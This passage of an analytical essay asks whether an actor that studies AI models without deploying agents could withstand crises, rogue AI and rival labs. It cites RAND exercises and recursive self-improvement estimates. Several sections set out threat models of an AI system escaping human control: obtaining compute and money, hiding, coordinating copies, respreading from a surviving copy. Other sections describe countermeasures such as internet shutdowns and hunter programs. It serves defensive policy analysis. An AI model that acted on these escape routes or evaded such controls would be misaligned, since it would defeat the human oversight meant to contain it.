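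The design took two days because scientists had done the difficult thinking earlier. Their work on MERS, a related virus, had shown that two small changes to the spike protein would hold it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which is the best shape for the immune system to learn to recognize. They could make the same changes to the new virus's spike protein. Moderna had also spent years developing a way to deliver genetic instructions, and it could adapt this method to a new protein without starting again.

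The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to extend this approach. In 2021 it set out the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The G7 governments backed the goal that year. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, received authorisation 326 days after the release of the virus's genetic sequence.

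CEPI plans to save most of the time by working before an outbreak. Researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines for the roughly 25 families of viruses known to infect people. They would already know which doses were safe and which immune responses were likely to protect, so regulators could act on less new evidence. Trial sites and factories would also be ready. A hundred days would still not be enough to vaccinate everyone, and researchers facing a virus from an unfamiliar family would have much less earlier work to use.

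This is a good use for microscope AI. People could study a model trained on viral proteins, learn which features are good targets for vaccines, and test the findings years before an outbreak. A 30-day study begun only after an outbreak would have lengthened Moderna's schedule by 9 per cent, but it would take up 30 per cent of a 100-day schedule. Faster vaccine development therefore makes early study more important, as faster clinical trials would in ordinary drug research.

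### Whether any of these crises needed an AI agent

The time available to respond ranged from under two seconds to most of a year, but it did not predict how well people coped. Load shedding succeeded in 2006 with only seconds to act, whereas Knight Capital failed despite having 45 minutes.

| Crisis | Time available | What acted | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid split, 2006 | Seconds | Automatic load shedding | It worked |
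| Iberian blackout | Hours of warning, then under a minute | Load shedding and plant protections | Automatic reactors and correct protection settings |
| Flash crash | Minutes | Trading programs and automatic pauses | The same pauses on every exchange |
| Knight Capital | Minutes | A faulty trading program | An automatic stop at a capital limit |
| Patriot, 2003 | About a minute for the Tornado | Automated classification and its operators | A wider picture of air traffic |
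| Covid-19 | Months | Scientists, trials and factories | Prototype vaccines and trial sites ready beforehand |

Prepared rules worked best when one measurement reliably signalled danger and one action with fairly minor drawbacks reduced it, whatever the cause. For example, relays can disconnect load when grid frequency falls, and exchanges can pause trading when prices move suddenly. Load shedding did not help in Spain because the relays measured the wrong quantity, and Patriot's rules suited a different mixture of aircraft and missiles from the one it faced in Iraq. Better-informed people could have made a large difference at Knight and in Iraq, and perhaps in Spain during the morning before the collapse.

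None of these cases shows that a general AI agent was necessary. An agent in the Spanish control room might have connected the remaining reactors within the 57 seconds, but an ordinary voltage relay could have done the same. To do more, the agent would have needed measurements and controls that the grid lacked. Operators couldn't monitor or switch most rooftop solar panels, and six months after the blackout the investigators still didn't know why the plants near Badajoz had disconnected.

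However, these cases are weak evidence that agents will never be necessary. In most of them, nobody had a capable AI agent to deploy, so we can't tell how well one would have done. It is also easier to identify the right rule after an investigation. Spain's grid operators learned which relay to install only after a national blackout. An agent would be most valuable before anyone has that knowledge, the first time something goes wrong in a new way.

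Unlike an accident, an attack can be planned around gaps in the protections. To bring down a grid, a hacker could study the plants' settings, pick a morning when the voltage was already high, and disconnect the generators that were holding it down. Automatic reactors would make this harder, but the hacker could study them too.

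## Whether an actor without agents can withstand rival AI systems

AI agents are not limited to the speed at which a human hacker can study a power grid's protections. An actor that refuses to deploy agents may still have to stop an AI system that has escaped human direction, hold out against a state or company that uses agents, or keep up with a laboratory whose AI helps build the next AI. These contests allow such different amounts of time that the actor could survive one and lose another.

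| Contest | Time budget | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped AI system | Minutes to days | Copies have spread too widely for anyone to remove them all |
| State or company with agents | Minutes in an attack, years as its wealth and forces grow | The damage is beyond repair, or the rival can dictate terms |
| Race in AI research | Months to a few years | The rival has caught up and is moving faster |

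These budgets are rough estimates. The one for escaped systems is the least certain, because it relies on computer worms and invented scenarios.

### An AI system that nobody directs

An escaped AI system would have to do more than a worm like Slammer, which only had to copy itself. It would also need powerful computers to run on, money or stolen accounts to pay for them, and ways for its copies to work together, stay hidden and adapt when defenders respond. Each of these needs gives defenders a chance to catch it. For example, they can check who is renting large numbers of AI chips or set up decoy servers that reveal an intruder. Early systems would probably fail at one of these tasks soon. But a system that managed them all could recover from almost any clean-up, since a single surviving copy could spread again.

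Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, and three colleagues wanted to know what American officials would need in such a crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times over two months from spring 2025. There were 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour run, between 11 and 14 of them played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They faced the same story in two turns:

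1. A cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, the officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Nobody knows what they want.

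In the first turn, participants most wanted to know who had attacked, because the best response depended on the attacker and they could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a move against Taiwan. If it was a terrorist group, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an escaped AI, they needed China's help immediately to close off networks.

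They also could not tell whether more attacks were coming, which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down only those. In the second turn they wanted to understand the AI's goals, but it did not communicate with them.

Some of what they asked for is close to microscope AI. They wanted to capture copies of the hostile model and analyse them quickly, perhaps with help from AI laboratories. People who had spent years studying similar models would have a head start, and might recognise whose model it was. But they would have unusually little time. Interpretability researchers have mostly extracted one finding at a time, and the copies still at large could change during the analysis.

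Participants also looked for steps worth taking no matter who was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. An actor without agents could prepare all of these. But in every run, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI too.

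The exercise is better evidence of what officials lack than of which defence would work. Its designers wrote the second turn in advance, so good advice in the first turn could not stop the agents from spreading. They also chose the one-week interval, which is not an estimate of how long attribution would take. They told participants to assume that infrastructure was about as vulnerable as in 2025. This ruled out the main hope of an actor without agents, which is to make infrastructure less vulnerable in the years beforehand.

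### Pulses, an internet shutdown and hunter programs

Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice if those preparations fail and the system spreads around the world.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses could still wreck the power grid, which people might need more than the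 AI does, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

Shutting down the internet would keep the AI's copies from spreading and coordinating, but the internet has no off switch. The easiest target may be the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But many other servers keep copies of the addresses, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail, and an AI could still use the numerical addresses directly. A worm as fast as Slammer would have finished spreading long before then.

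The government could also try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but many of those companies are abroad. Cutting the physical connections would be harder, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of submarine cables. Vermeer thinks attacks on the naming and routing systems might work for a time, but that severing every physical connection is probably infeasible. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

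The last resort is specialised AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the escaped system needs. Another would hunt the escaped system and delete it. Vermeer considers these more likely to work than the other two options, though highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control may be unable to beat an opponent with no such limits. But its owners could give it whole data centres, while the escaped system would have to steal its computing power.

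Vermeer calls these programs tool AI, because people would remove or restrict their agency. But a program that spreads by itself, modifies itself and attacks other programs chooses and carries out actions, so it is an agent. An actor limited to microscope AI therefore could not use the option that Vermeer thinks most likely to work.

His comparison covers only options with global reach, so it leaves out local measures such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to a data centre. He expects these to be an important part of any defence, and argues that governments could carry them out quickly if they had agreed on them before the crisis. An actor without agents can prepare such measures as well as anyone. They work best while the escaped system is still in a few known places, so they depend on early detection.

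*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* raises the possibility that people who only let AI systems follow simple instructions, such as an order to shoot a particular robot, might lose to an opponent that acts at superhuman speed. The essay also asks whether people would have to hand power to other AI systems to win, and whether they would then have to keep building stronger ones in case another rogue was hiding.

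One answer is Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that if people solve the problem of making AI systems do what they intend, their systems should compete for control as effectively as any rogue system, by copying whatever strategy works. This gives little reassurance to an actor without agents. Its people might learn the winning strategy by studying a model, but they could not carry out the parts that require thousands of decisions a minute.

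### Riding out a rival's lead

A rival state or company usually has aims that people can understand, and something to lose. It may already use agents. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Ordinary cyber defence applies to such attacks, with the same gaps as before. A state that relies on it also has to worry that its rival's agents may keep improving for years.

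Many people expect the first state to develop AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If so, an actor without agents loses in the end, however well it defends itself today. In a mathematical model of the race from RAND, each state weighs the perceived benefit of moving first against the perceived risks, so belief in a first-mover advantage can speed up the race even if the belief is false. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, and their advice depended on how much time they thought they had.

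In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI makes possible, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. This would mean making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing, AI-enabled forces. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers found ways to make their nuclear rivalry more stable. Missiles on submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack, so neither side had to fire first, or decide within minutes, to be sure of striking back.

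Much of this would not require agents. A country can keep spare transformers, manual controls for its water supply and computers that are never connected to a network. Its leaders can then take a week to decide how to retaliate, and the certainty of retaliation can still deter an attack. Deterrence fails, though, if the country cannot identify the attacker, which was the first problem in Robot Insurgency. It also fails against an escaped AI that has no territory or population to lose.

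Countering forces that change quickly is harder. People could, for example, study a model of the rival's drones and work out how to jam them, but they would have to start again whenever the rival's agents redesigned the drones. If the redesigns came faster than people could learn, the country would need its own agents or a defence that works against any design. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy allows either. Someone who wants to withstand a rival's lead without using agents has to assume that enough defences of the second kind exist.

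*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* explains that if people could stop a superintelligence when it tries to do harm, they would also be protected against a terrorist, hostile state or company that used one to seize power. They would not need to control who builds which AI systems. Such defences would be difficult to build, and an actor without agents would have to build them at the pace of human engineers.

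A country without agents also faces a slower, economic danger. In Sytsma's comparison, the economy with agents ended up about 1.65 times as large as the one without them at the median growth rates. If the richer country spent 4 per cent of its income on defence, the poorer one would have to spend 6.6 per cent to match it. The average ratio between the two economies was 3.6, at which the poorer country would have to spend 14.4 per cent. Most countries could afford 6.6 per cent in an emergency, but few could sustain 14.4 per cent in peacetime.

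A rival's agents may also harm the rival. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes competition in AI partly as a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that avoided a disaster could overtake a faster-growing country that suffered one. This supports caution in general, though a serious accident with a rival's agents might also harm other countries.

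Some strategists would rather stop the rival from getting that far. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang propose relying on the threat that great powers will attack one another's AI projects to enforce limits. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues instead for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. An actor without agents would gain most from its rivals' restraint, but it has less to offer in return because it has already given up what it would ask them to limit.

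### How a short delay grows in AI research

Delay does the most harm in AI research, because each advance can speed up the next. People call this recursive self-improvement when each generation of models largely builds its successor. Even when AI does only part of the work, a fixed delay can leave an actor further and further behind.

In an example with invented numbers, two laboratories start at the same time, and each needs 12 months to build its first new generation of models. Each generation makes work on the next 25 per cent faster. One laboratory puts its models to work immediately, while the other spends three months studying each model before building the next. The example favours the second laboratory, because it assumes that studying a model helps people as much as running one helps the rival.

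| Generation | Finished without study (month) | Finished with study (month) | Rival's latest generation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 35.4 | 44.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 40.3 | 52.3 | 9 |

By the fifth generation, the second laboratory has spent only 12 months on study but is four generations behind. Each month of delay sets it back more than the one before because the rival gets more done in that month.

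The example cannot hold for long, because taken literally it has the rival finish infinitely many generations by month 60. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* ("AI Begins to 'Self-Improve': Are We Really Finished?", 2026) lists several reasons why real progress should be slower. Training a large model takes months and huge amounts of electricity, and new data centres take years to build. Easy improvements run out, and it is hard to check automatically whether a new scientific idea is any good.

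Under such limits, the gap still grows, but more slowly. If every generation took at least six months to build, however much AI helped, the rival would eventually need six months per generation, and the laboratory that studied its models would need nine. The laboratory would fall another generation behind every 18 months. It could avoid this only by studying each model during another necessary step, as a drug team can study a model during a clinical trial.

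### Mixed evidence from autumn 2026

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, but it was less clear how much this sped up their research. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) stated that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Huxiu, AI had made 91.3 per cent of the company's code changes by September, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave instructions fewer than three times. In the other 88.1 per cent, people still set the direction, corrected mistakes or rewrote important parts.

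Amdahl's law explains how AI can write nearly all the code without speeding up a project much. If writing code took 30 per cent of a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would finish about 1.4 times as fast. If people then spent more time checking the code, that gain could disappear.

The head of Google DeepMind gave a different impression in an interview on 29 November, according to Huxiu. He said that earlier models had helped to design, develop and test their successors, and credited this for much of the recent improvement in Gemini. Both accounts could be true, since progress could have sped up after September, or AI could have replaced other sources of progress without increasing the total. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a company has reasons to present its models as exceptional.

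METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

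METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, a laboratory with AI's help progresses 1.9 times as fast as before, while an otherwise identical laboratory without it would progress 1.18 times as fast. The laboratory with AI would therefore be about 1.6 times as fast as the one without, which is enough for the slower laboratory to lose a long race but is far from explosive acceleration.

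Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and thinks full self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also considers the finding significant, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

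Inventing a new method is one kind of messier work. If coming up with good ideas turns out to be the slowest part of research, people who study their models could keep up where it matters most, and understanding models better might even give them more ideas. They would still lose time on the engineering and the many small experiments that agents now do for their rivals. METR's figures do not show whether ideas or this other work will matter more, and the models are changing quickly.

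### How long a large lead would last

A laboratory that is far enough ahead of its rivals can move more slowly for a while without being overtaken. According to Hubinger, Olah's condition for relying on microscope AI was that a laboratory have such a lead and very good interpretability tools.

How long depends on the size of the lead and the difference in speed. If the leader is G points ahead on some measure of ability and gains m points a year, while the follower gains f points a year, the lead lasts

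T = G / (f − m)

years, provided that f is greater than m. The leader has to learn what it needs from its models, and build something with that knowledge, before T runs out.

Epoch AI's index of AI abilities can supply plausible speeds. Epoch's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Suppose the leader is 15 points ahead, about a year's progress at the later rate, and needs 12 months to learn from its models and prepare. A follower whose AI makes its research 1.6 times as fast would gain 24 points a year.

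| Leader gains per year | Follower gains per year | Lead lasts | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 15 points | Indefinitely | No limit |
| 15 points | 24 points | 20 months | 8 months |
| 8 points | 24 points | 11 months | None |
| 0 points | 24 points | 7.5 months | None |

A lead of one year's progress is therefore enough only if the leader keeps gaining more than 9 points a year, or 60 per cent of the old pace, while it studies its models. If it stops to understand them properly, the follower overtakes it before the work is done. To have two years for learning and preparation, a leader would need to start 18 points ahead if it gained 15 points a year, or 32 points ahead if it gained only 8. At the recent pace, the whole field takes more than two years to gain 32 points.

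The formula also assumes constant speeds, which favours the leader. Suppose the follower starts at 24 points a year and its rate rises steadily by 10 points each year, because better models speed up its research. A leader that gains a constant 15 points a year would then lose its 15-point lead in about 13 months instead of 20.

Better interpretability tools help by shortening the learning time. If they also reveal how to train better models, they raise m. This may be why Olah's condition includes very good tools as well as a lead. If tools cut the learning time from 12 months to three, even the leader that stopped completely would have four and a half months left.

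A lead on a benchmark also overstates what an actor without agents can do. The benchmark measures what models can do when people run them, but the leader can use only what its staff have understood from studying its model. A follower may therefore be able to do more by running a weaker model. The follower could also eliminate the lead by stealing the leader's model, and it might use that model without first studying it as the leader would want to.

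Rules that slow everyone down would lengthen the lead. Huxiu reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model for research on its successor. In the example of the two laboratories, a 90-day wait for both would remove the disadvantage of spending three months on study. But an American law would not bind a laboratory in China, so an actor that feared a Chinese rival would need an agreement between the two governments.

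The leader also has to watch more than its closest rival. If Yudkowsky is right that five other developers will become just as dangerous within two years, the lead that matters is over whichever of them is catching up fastest and taking the least care. Two years might be long enough for people to learn from their models how to build a safe agent or finish a set of defences, but not if they first had to develop the interpretability tools.
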